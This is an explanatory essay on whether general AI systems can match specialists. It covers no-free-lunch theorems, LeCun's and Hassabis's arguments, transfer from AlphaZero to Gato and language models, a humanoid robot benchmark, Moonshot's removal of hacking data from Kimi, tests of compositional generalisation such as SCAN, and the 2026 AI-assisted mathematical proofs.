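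Goldblum and colleagues argue that software can choose the right specialist for each job, so people don't have to. Even if it picked from 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out cases, the chosen model's measured accuracy would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) attributes the large amount of structure in real problems to the laws of physics, which produce only a tiny fraction of all imaginable data sets. The Poggio Lab at MIT attributes it to computation, arguing that functions a computer can calculate efficiently are made of simpler parts that each depend on only a few inputs.

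Goldfeder and colleagues cite a version of the no-free-lunch theorem about optimisation, which means searching for the best option. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, if every problem in a set is equally likely, this version holds exactly when rearranging the values in any problem always produces another problem in the set. For someone looking for the highest point on a map, a real landscape would have to be no more likely than the same map with its altitudes shuffled. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

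In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that a learner succeeds to the extent that its assumptions fit the world, and that a preference for short programs is one such assumption, which the theorems neither support nor rule out. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly finds that one can justify a preference for simplicity only relative to a chosen set of hypotheses. The case for general learners therefore depends on evidence that their biases have worked in many domains, which doesn't guarantee that they will work in the next one. A preference for simplicity can also fail when the data has a simple source, because a short program can produce encrypted text that looks random to anyone without the key.

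A weaker version of the theorem holds despite all these replies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that any learner that relies on data alone will fail in some situation where another learner succeeds. Every such learner needs some inductive bias. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that without one, a language model could at best reproduce its training data. In this sense humans and language models are both specialists, but a bias can still cover an enormous range of problems.

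### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun gave another mathematical argument in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to detect whether some pattern is present. Each possible task assigns a yes or a no to every combination of on and off fibres. With three fibres there would be 2³ = 8 combinations and 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 combinations and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. (LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 as the number of tasks, but the correct figure strengthens his point.) The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these tasks, so he concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

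This argument applies to every physical machine. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes a calculation that a typical function of more than 260 on-off inputs would take more bits to write down than there are atoms in the universe. So even a computer built from all the matter in existence would be ridiculously specialised. If "specialised" applies to that computer, to a person and to Deep Blue, we can't use it to distinguish between them.

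Almost all of the functions LeCun counts are arbitrary lists of yes-or-no answers, so it matters little that we can't compute them. He suspects that we also miss patterns that matter. Physicists, for example, describe a gas by a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, and treat the unknown details of how its molecules move as entropy. LeCun says that motion may have strong structure that humans cannot perceive. That is possible, but his count isn't evidence for it, because nearly all the functions he counts have no pattern.

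LeCun's thought experiment in the same interview is more convincing. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart. An artificial network that connects every unit to every input would learn equally well either way. The brain's reliance on neighbouring signals would therefore be a real specialisation, because another finite machine could lack it. However, nobody has done the experiment, and the image networks that learned from tables show that a learner built for local patterns can sometimes manage without them, although those tables had far fewer columns than an eye has nerve fibres.

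### Hassabis's Turing-machine argument

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. Hassabis says human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He argues that such an architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

This doesn't show what a system can do with finite time and memory. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but there are more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. A Turing machine would eventually finish, but Carlsen and every physical computer would not. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be equivalent to a Turing machine, so the argument can't explain why a brain is more general than that computer. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that even if brains are approximately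 Turing machines, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Current language models are limited too. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers do a bounded amount of computation for each input, and that their finite context window keeps them from being true Turing machines even when they write out their reasoning. Paper can extend a person's memory and files can extend a model's, but both remain limited.

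Hassabis's argument also conflates being able to run any program with being able to find the right one from data. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong, however much data it sees. A second program could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related results by Gordon Belot, in which every computable learner has an "evil twin" that does well only in situations where the original learner does not.

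So no single program can learn every computable pattern from data alone, even with unlimited time and memory. Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is false. But people do not have to learn from data alone, because someone can tell them the rule.

His argument is still partly right. A pocket calculator could not learn chess however much memory it had, because its designers fixed what it can do. A brain or a large network can learn tasks that nobody had in mind when its basic structure came about. Both are therefore more general than a calculator, even though neither can learn everything.

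### The sense of "general" that survives

No finite system can be universal, so generality has to be a matter of degree. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but without a formula. Humans have obvious limits by this definition. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that combining all these abilities into a single score would require arbitrary choices, but they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

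This is enough for "AGI" to mean AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. An AI could match that breadth even if LeCun is right that humans are specialists, so his argument is an objection to the name "AGI" and not to the possibility of building it.

Generality in this sense doesn't require a single all-purpose mechanism. Chemla and Nefdt point out that one large network could contain separate networks for different tasks, plus a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. It is hard to tell whether an artificial network or a brain works this way. Someone who asked such a system for a translation and then for help with a tax form might never notice that separate networks were handling the two tasks. They would notice if they gave it a task that none of the networks could do alone, because the system would have to combine the networks' abilities or learn something new.

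## Can training on narrow objectives produce broad ability?

Gradient descent works by improving a number, and nobody knows how to express "be broadly capable" as one. Every deep learning system therefore trains on an objective that looks narrow, such as winning at Go or predicting the next token. Systems have still become much broader in ability over the past ten years, starting with DeepMind's game-playing programs.

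### One method, many networks

Game programs have long had two parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions the search reaches. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue used it too. Engineers wrote most of Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned its own. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search then used both networks to sample promising continuations, because Go has too many to examine exhaustively.

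AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, needed only the rules and no human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Suppose it gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. The search explores both, finds that B leads to better positions, and spends 70% of its effort on B. The search has therefore produced a better opinion than the network's first guess, and training moves the network towards it. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is:

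loss = (*z* − *v*)² − the sum, over all moves, of π × ln *p*

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and π is the share of the search that went to each move. In the example, the second part of the loss falls from 0.79 to 0.61 as the network comes to match the search, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

Nothing in this loop is specific to Go. DeepMind also ran it on chess and shogi, and the resulting systems beat the leading programs at all three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the chess network could not play Go, and nothing learned from chess helped with shogi. Each trained system was therefore as narrow as AlphaGo, even though the training method had become more general.

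MuZero (2019) did not need the rules to plan ahead. It learned one function that turns what it observes into an internal state, another that predicts the next state and reward after each action, and a third that outputs *p* and *v*. Its search used these predictions in place of the rules. These functions form a world model, which is limited because training only pushed it to predict what mattered for choosing moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, again with a new network for each game.

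DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens and trained Gato to predict the words and actions in its data. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. However, most of the experts it copied were specialist programs that someone had to build first. Gato also showed little transfer between tasks. Training on the other tasks helped it learn some new ones faster, but did not help with the Atari game Boxing, which looks very different from the rest of its data.

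### Why predicting text teaches many skills

Next-token prediction is no broader an objective than winning at Go, but text is far more varied than Go positions. After "17 × 6 =", a model that can multiply will predict better than one that can't. After a French sentence and the words "In English:", it helps to be able to translate, and in the record of a chess game it helps to keep track of the board. Training minimises the average loss over all of these:

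average loss = the sum, over kinds of text, of (share of tokens × loss on that kind)

Any skill that lowers the loss on some tokens lowers the average loss. Suppose sums make up one token in 10,000, and learning to add cuts the loss on them from 2 to 0.1. The average falls by only 0.00019, so the model will probably learn more common patterns first. This plausibly explains why larger models trained on more text acquire skills that smaller ones lack. A lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a skill the way a person would, since memorising common sums also lowers it.

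In-context learning can arise in the same way. A French–English glossary might contain the lines "chien – dog", "chat – cat" and "cheval –". A model that uses the earlier lines to work out what kind of list this is will give "horse" a higher probability. Documents contain millions of different lists, tables and repeated formats, so a model predicts better if it learns a procedure for finding the pattern in the text in its context window. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one simple part of such a procedure, which they called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Ms Okafor" appeared on the first page, "Okafor" becomes more likely after the next "Ms".

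### When tasks help and hurt each other

Transfer is positive when learning one task improves performance at another, and negative when it makes performance worse. Both can happen in the model of flat prices, where a single weight *w* stood for the price per square metre. Suppose flats sell for 4,000 euros per square metre in one city and 2,000 in another. A model with one shared weight, trained equally on flats of the same size from both cities, settles at *w* = 3 (3,000 euros) and is wrong about every flat. Adding a second weight that depends on the city removes the conflict. If the second city supplied only ten flats, training on the first city would also improve predictions for the second, because the model could learn a shared weight for the higher price of top floors from the first city's thousands of examples.

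Negative transfer still happens in large networks, although they have more room to keep conflicting tasks apart. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate 5,000 conversations, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 71.6% to 46.2%. Imitating 5,000 worked mathematics solutions cut its score on hard science questions from 43.4% to 10.1%. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 10% must often be failing to give a usable answer, so the second drop probably isn't all lost knowledge.

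### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win partly because of negative transfer. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't favour specialists by itself. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. The network refines its estimates of which positions are close and then outputs coordinates for the atoms. In 2020 this design was far ahead of every rival in the field's blind prediction contest.

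Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that use more computing power well tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect future protein systems to rely less on their designers' knowledge of biology but still to benefit from training on proteins alone. They argue that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it becomes specialised internally.

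That "unless" is a large exception, because many leading models may already meet the condition. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router network sends each token to a few of them. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a model of this kind with 2.8 trillion parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as a sign that uniform sharing doesn't work. But the experts learn together from one objective and share the rest of the network, and they need not correspond to subjects. When Mistral AI's researchers examined their Mixtral model in 2024, they found no obvious division of experts by topic, although some other models show more of one. No expert can do anything alone, so it would be odd to count such a model as a team of specialists.

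A general agent can also run AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist does. So AlphaFold's success shows that a specialized system can be the best at a task, but not that general systems must lack that ability.

In mathematics, general models quickly overtook specialist ones. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The next year, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 on that year's problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and Google had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematics.

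General and specialised models are more evenly matched in robotics. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines the results of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialised robot models. Astra did very well when a task needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. The specialised models were better at precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, but could not cope with changes in what the task meant. With a couple more tasks that Astra was bad at, another model might have come first. RoboDojo therefore can't settle which kind of model is better overall, but it shows that a general model can now compete with specialised ones on simulated robot tasks.

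In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model only to break a job into steps such as "obtain a rag", while other software moved the robot. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra can itself specify the gripper's exact positions, but has to pause for seconds before each movement. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will replace specialized systems, because it reacts too slowly and is too large to run on board a robot. These limits may keep specialized systems in use even where a general model is more capable. Epoch AI finds that specialized systems already work well in the simpler jobs that companies give to robots, such as warehouse picking.

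### The humanoid test

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported a larger test of how well skills from text and code carry over to controlling a body. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

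Success varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal without moving any packages. Those four tasks were 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that whenever a robot succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without gripping it. This fits the idea that knowledge and planning transfer well from text and code, while grasping transfers badly.

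The score has several other possible explanations. One is that a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the language models didn't have to learn to do it. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues varied how directly language models controlled a range of robots. The models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but could do real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The controller may therefore account for much of the walking in the humanoid test.

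The software connecting the model to the robot also matters a great deal. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With new control software and the same limit on calls to the model, its successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A low score on laundry could reflect poor control software as well as a lack of skill.

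The training data is a harder problem, because if OpenAI trained Astra on robot simulations, its success would come partly from ordinary learning rather than transfer. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 on the test's scale, which gives partial credit. The test can't show whether general improvement or relevant training caused that jump.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Measuring transfer properly would require training two versions of a model, one with material on a task and one without. Moonshot AI did something close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from mid-training (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. It then tested how well the model could find and exploit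 software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, puts the score of K3.1 Pro's predecessor at 33%.

The version with cyber material gained 57.5 points over the predecessor, and the version without it gained 48, or about five-sixths as much. This suggests that skill at coding and at working through long problems transfers to hacking. That would be transfer between closely related skills, because anyone who looks for bugs to fix them is doing much of an attacker's work.

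Three things complicate this reading. First, the new model differs from its predecessor in much more than hacking data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, any of which could have helped.

K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The later training may have taught the model to use that knowledge better, in which case the 48 points are not evidence that it could have learned hacking from ordinary code alone. A filter can also miss security material, especially when security fixes appear throughout normal software projects.

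Removing the specialist data doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, though the loss looks smaller as a fall in the success rate from 90.5% to 81%. This is good evidence that specialist data still adds something. The comparison with K3 is much weaker evidence of how far general skill transfers, because better coding doesn't obviously account for the jump in hacking performance. On one of Moonshot's own tests of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up only from K3's 55.95%.

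### Does training on checkable tasks spread?

Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because software can score attempts, but no program can check a business strategy or a piece of advice in the same way. Much human work can't be checked this way either, so it matters a lot for AGI whether training on checkable tasks also makes models better at the rest.

Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. They kept the reinforcement learning algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed, and varied only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. One type came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other came from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The last column of the table shows the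 percentage of open-ended requests on which a language model judge preferred the trained model's response to one from an early version of GPT-4.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
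| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved performance on other tasks. It raised the score for code by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. On open-ended requests, it produced about 70% of the gain from direct training on chat in one test and 45% in another. Imitating mathematics solutions did not improve performance on open-ended requests, so the content of the problems can't explain the gain by itself.

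But this transfer was limited. General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 65.0 on the same open-ended requests. In this study, training on chat improved mathematics more than training on checkable questions improved chat. It almost matched training on mathematics itself, falling behind mainly on the hardest competition problems.

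A sceptic could say that the base model had never learned to be an assistant, so any reinforcement learning might help by teaching it to answer clearly and stop. That would explain a large early gain followed by a plateau. A leading model of 2026 has already learned those habits, so more training on mathematics might improve its open-ended work less. For a judge, preferring one chat answer to another is also very different from knowing whether a business strategy was good.

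Researchers' attempts to extend the method beyond checkable tasks suggest that they don't expect those tasks to be enough. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the checker with the model's own probability of producing a reference answer, so reasoning earns more reward when it makes that answer more likely. This works for questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, but someone still has to supply a good reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that subjective tasks still need human feedback. Moonshot also seems to doubt that narrow training is enough. It trains across hundreds of domains, and would have little reason to build so many training environments if it expected gains from mathematics and code to spread to everything else.

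Scientific research includes work that a program can check, such as whether code runs, and work that is much harder to check automatically, such as whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. The experiment had no comparison group of agents without training on checkable tasks, so it can't measure how much that training transfers to other work.

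## Do neural networks reason beyond their training data?

However many tasks a network trains on, it will meet new combinations of them. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of machine for handling such combinations. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because people apply the same rules to the parts of both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A network learns associations between inputs and outputs, and learning the right ones for one sentence doesn't guarantee learning them for the other. They accepted that engineers could build a symbolic system out of a network, but thought the symbols and rules would then explain its success.

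Gary Marcus gave a sharper example in 1998. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, and every example is even, so the last digit is always 0. Given the odd number 1111, a simple network outputs 1110. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights that multiply it never changed. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus argues that neural networks, including language models, generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it.

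"Copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the even binary numbers equally well, so the examples don't determine which rule is right. People prefer the first. Marcus's complaint is therefore that networks have the wrong inductive bias, which researchers can test.

### "Jump around left"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test of compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. A network must translate commands into sequences drawn from six possible actions. The test has 20,910 commands, made from 13 words. In the hardest version, the training data includes many kinds of commands for walking, running and looking, but "jump" appears only by itself.

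| Command | Correct actions | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| walk | walk | Yes |
| walk around left | turn left, walk (four times) | Yes |
| jump | jump | Yes |
| jump around left | turn left, jump (four times) | No |

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were the standard design before transformers. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy, so these networks were doing much more than memorising. But on new commands containing "jump", the best network got 1.2% right.

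*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes this failure to biases in the training set, where "jump" appeared only as a complete command and the correct output was always a single jump. As with the even numbers, the network learned a pattern that held without exception in its training data.

The networks also did poorly when the answers were longer than those in training. When the training examples needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best accuracy was 20.8%. The networks might have been stopping too early, so Lake and Baroni gave them the correct length of each answer. That raised the best accuracy only to 60.2%.

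Not everyone thought SCAN was a good test. Lake and Baroni, with João Loula, tried again in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) with words the networks had seen in many combinations, because seeing a word in only one context is an unusual way to learn it. They found considerably more generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Networks that did well on it could do badly at the reverse task of turning actions into commands.

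### Training a network to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in Nature in 2023, Lake and Baroni answered a challenge they had posed earlier. They took a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and changed only how it was trained, using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language. In one task, "dax" might stand for a red circle, "dax fep" for three red circles and "wif" for a green circle. The network then has to answer "wif fep" with three green circles. In the next task the same words mean something else, so memorising their meanings doesn't help. The network could reduce its loss only by learning a procedure for working out meanings from the examples and combining them, so this was direct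 training for in-context learning.

Lake and Baroni then gave the same new language to the network and to 25 people, with 14 examples to study and 10 instructions to carry out. People got 80.7% right and the network got 82.4%. The network's training had included some typical human mistakes, so a perfect score was not the goal. Of the seven models they compared, only MLC was both as systematic and as flexible as people. It also outperformed GPT-4, according to Devitt, who wrote New York University's announcement.

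On SCAN itself, MLC got almost all the new "jump" commands right but all the longer sequences wrong. In 2022, Google researchers had already solved over 99% of the long commands by giving an OpenAI language model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones. SCAN had been online for years by then, so it might have been in the model's training data.

MLC refutes the claim that a standard network cannot be systematic. It doesn't show that ordinary training makes networks systematic, because Lake and Baroni designed thousands of tasks specifically to teach systematicity. Language models' training text contains some similar practice, since writers constantly introduce new terms and then use them in new sentences. Baroni said in 2023 that language models still struggled with compositional generalisation but had got better at it.

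### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often put the objection another way, saying that networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show why this is a poor dividing line. Under the common definition they use, a new case counts as interpolation if it falls within the convex hull of the training data. If we plot flats by floor area and age, the hull is everything inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. With more than 100 measurements per case, they find that new cases almost never fall inside the hull.

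A simple calculation shows why. A case is certainly outside the hull if any of its measurements is higher or lower than every value in the training data. With 1,000 training cases, the chance of this for any one measurement is 2/1,001, because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. If there are *d* independent measurements, the chance that all of them stay within range is:

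(1 − 2/1,001)^*d*

The chance is 99.8% for one measurement, 82% for 100, and 14% for 1,000. For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 measurements, it falls to about two in a billion. Real pixels aren't independent, so the exact numbers differ, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data sets.

By this definition, a network that recognises a cat in a new photo is extrapolating, so the claim that networks only interpolate is false. But this is weak evidence of their ability, because the definition makes extrapolation too easy. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent. How a new case differs from the training data matters more. A new cat photo has much the same patterns as the old ones, while "jump around left" breaks a pattern that "jump" followed throughout training.

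Extrapolation also has some mathematical support. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that it can be stable for certain very smooth functions of many variables. With one variable, a learner must improve much more slowly to extrapolate safely. With infinitely many, improvement is already slow within the training distribution, so extrapolating slows it relatively little. The proof requires smoothness, though, and commands aren't smooth in this sense because changing one word can change the whole answer.

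### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers along a line, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked them.

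On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi can apply the same rule to ten discs as to three, so this failure looks like what Marcus had been predicting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in a river crossing that needed only 11. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so familiarity probably helped.

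The most widely shared reply to Apple's paper was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls it an error-ridden joke. But it is correct that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the crossing is impossible, yet Apple counted these cases as failures.

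The reply's other main point, that models ran out of room to write their answers, explains less of their failure. With *n* discs, the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed at that size.

Occasional slips are a better explanation for the failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. At 99% per move, its chance is about one in 30,000. A model could therefore know the rule and still fail almost every time. This would also explain why it barely helped when Apple gave the models the algorithm in one experiment. Marcus could fairly reply that a conventional program would not make such slips.

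Later work shows that engineers can control these errors. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model and took votes among the answers. But they supplied the strategy, so the models didn't have to find it.

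Marcus cites a 2026 study from Tufts University as support for the Apple paper. The best robot model succeeded on 34% of attempts at a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, and neither robot model could solve the four-block version. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of attempts with three blocks and 78% with four. These results are for models that control robots, which have to handle the blocks as well as plan. Results for the leading language models of 2026 on Apple's puzzles are hard to find. An agent with a code tool could write a few lines that solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, so listing the moves without code has become a rather artificial test.

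### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because they have no published solution for a model to remember. In 2025, models seemed unlikely to solve such problems. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and struggled when a problem needed a new way of thinking. Ai2, a research institute that contributed to the work, gives the example of replacing an exhaustive count with a clever shortcut. Extra reinforcement learning helped small models solve harder versions of familiar problems, but hardly helped with problems that needed a new approach.

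On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), most results each came from a single prompt and took about three hours' worth of computing on average. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems. It also found that multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes at most on the order of *n*^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about *n*^2.37.

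Another result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

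The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

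### How far beyond the data did the proofs go?

These proofs can't be recall, since nobody had written them before. A checker surely helped by throwing out bad guesses, but the models still had to make good ones. If a proof has 50 steps and there are 100 plausible options at each, there are 10^100 possible routes. A model can't try them all, so it has to propose promising steps in situations that no text describes. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts also came without Lean code, and OpenAI has withdrawn only three of them, over a sign error.

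Much of this work combined known ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's weaker Riemann result combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Alpöge's letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the full proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for a simpler setting. Stepanov's method needs something hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge led the work towards a substitute, a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed its length.

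Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. A long proof requires this, so the proofs are strong evidence against the original objection even if all of them turn out to be combinations. The weaker objection, that nothing guarantees systematicity, still stands. Familiar wording also still matters. When Lixing Li of Oxford gave models a set of simple proofs in Lean with the usual names scrambled, which leaves the logic unchanged, all the models took longer.

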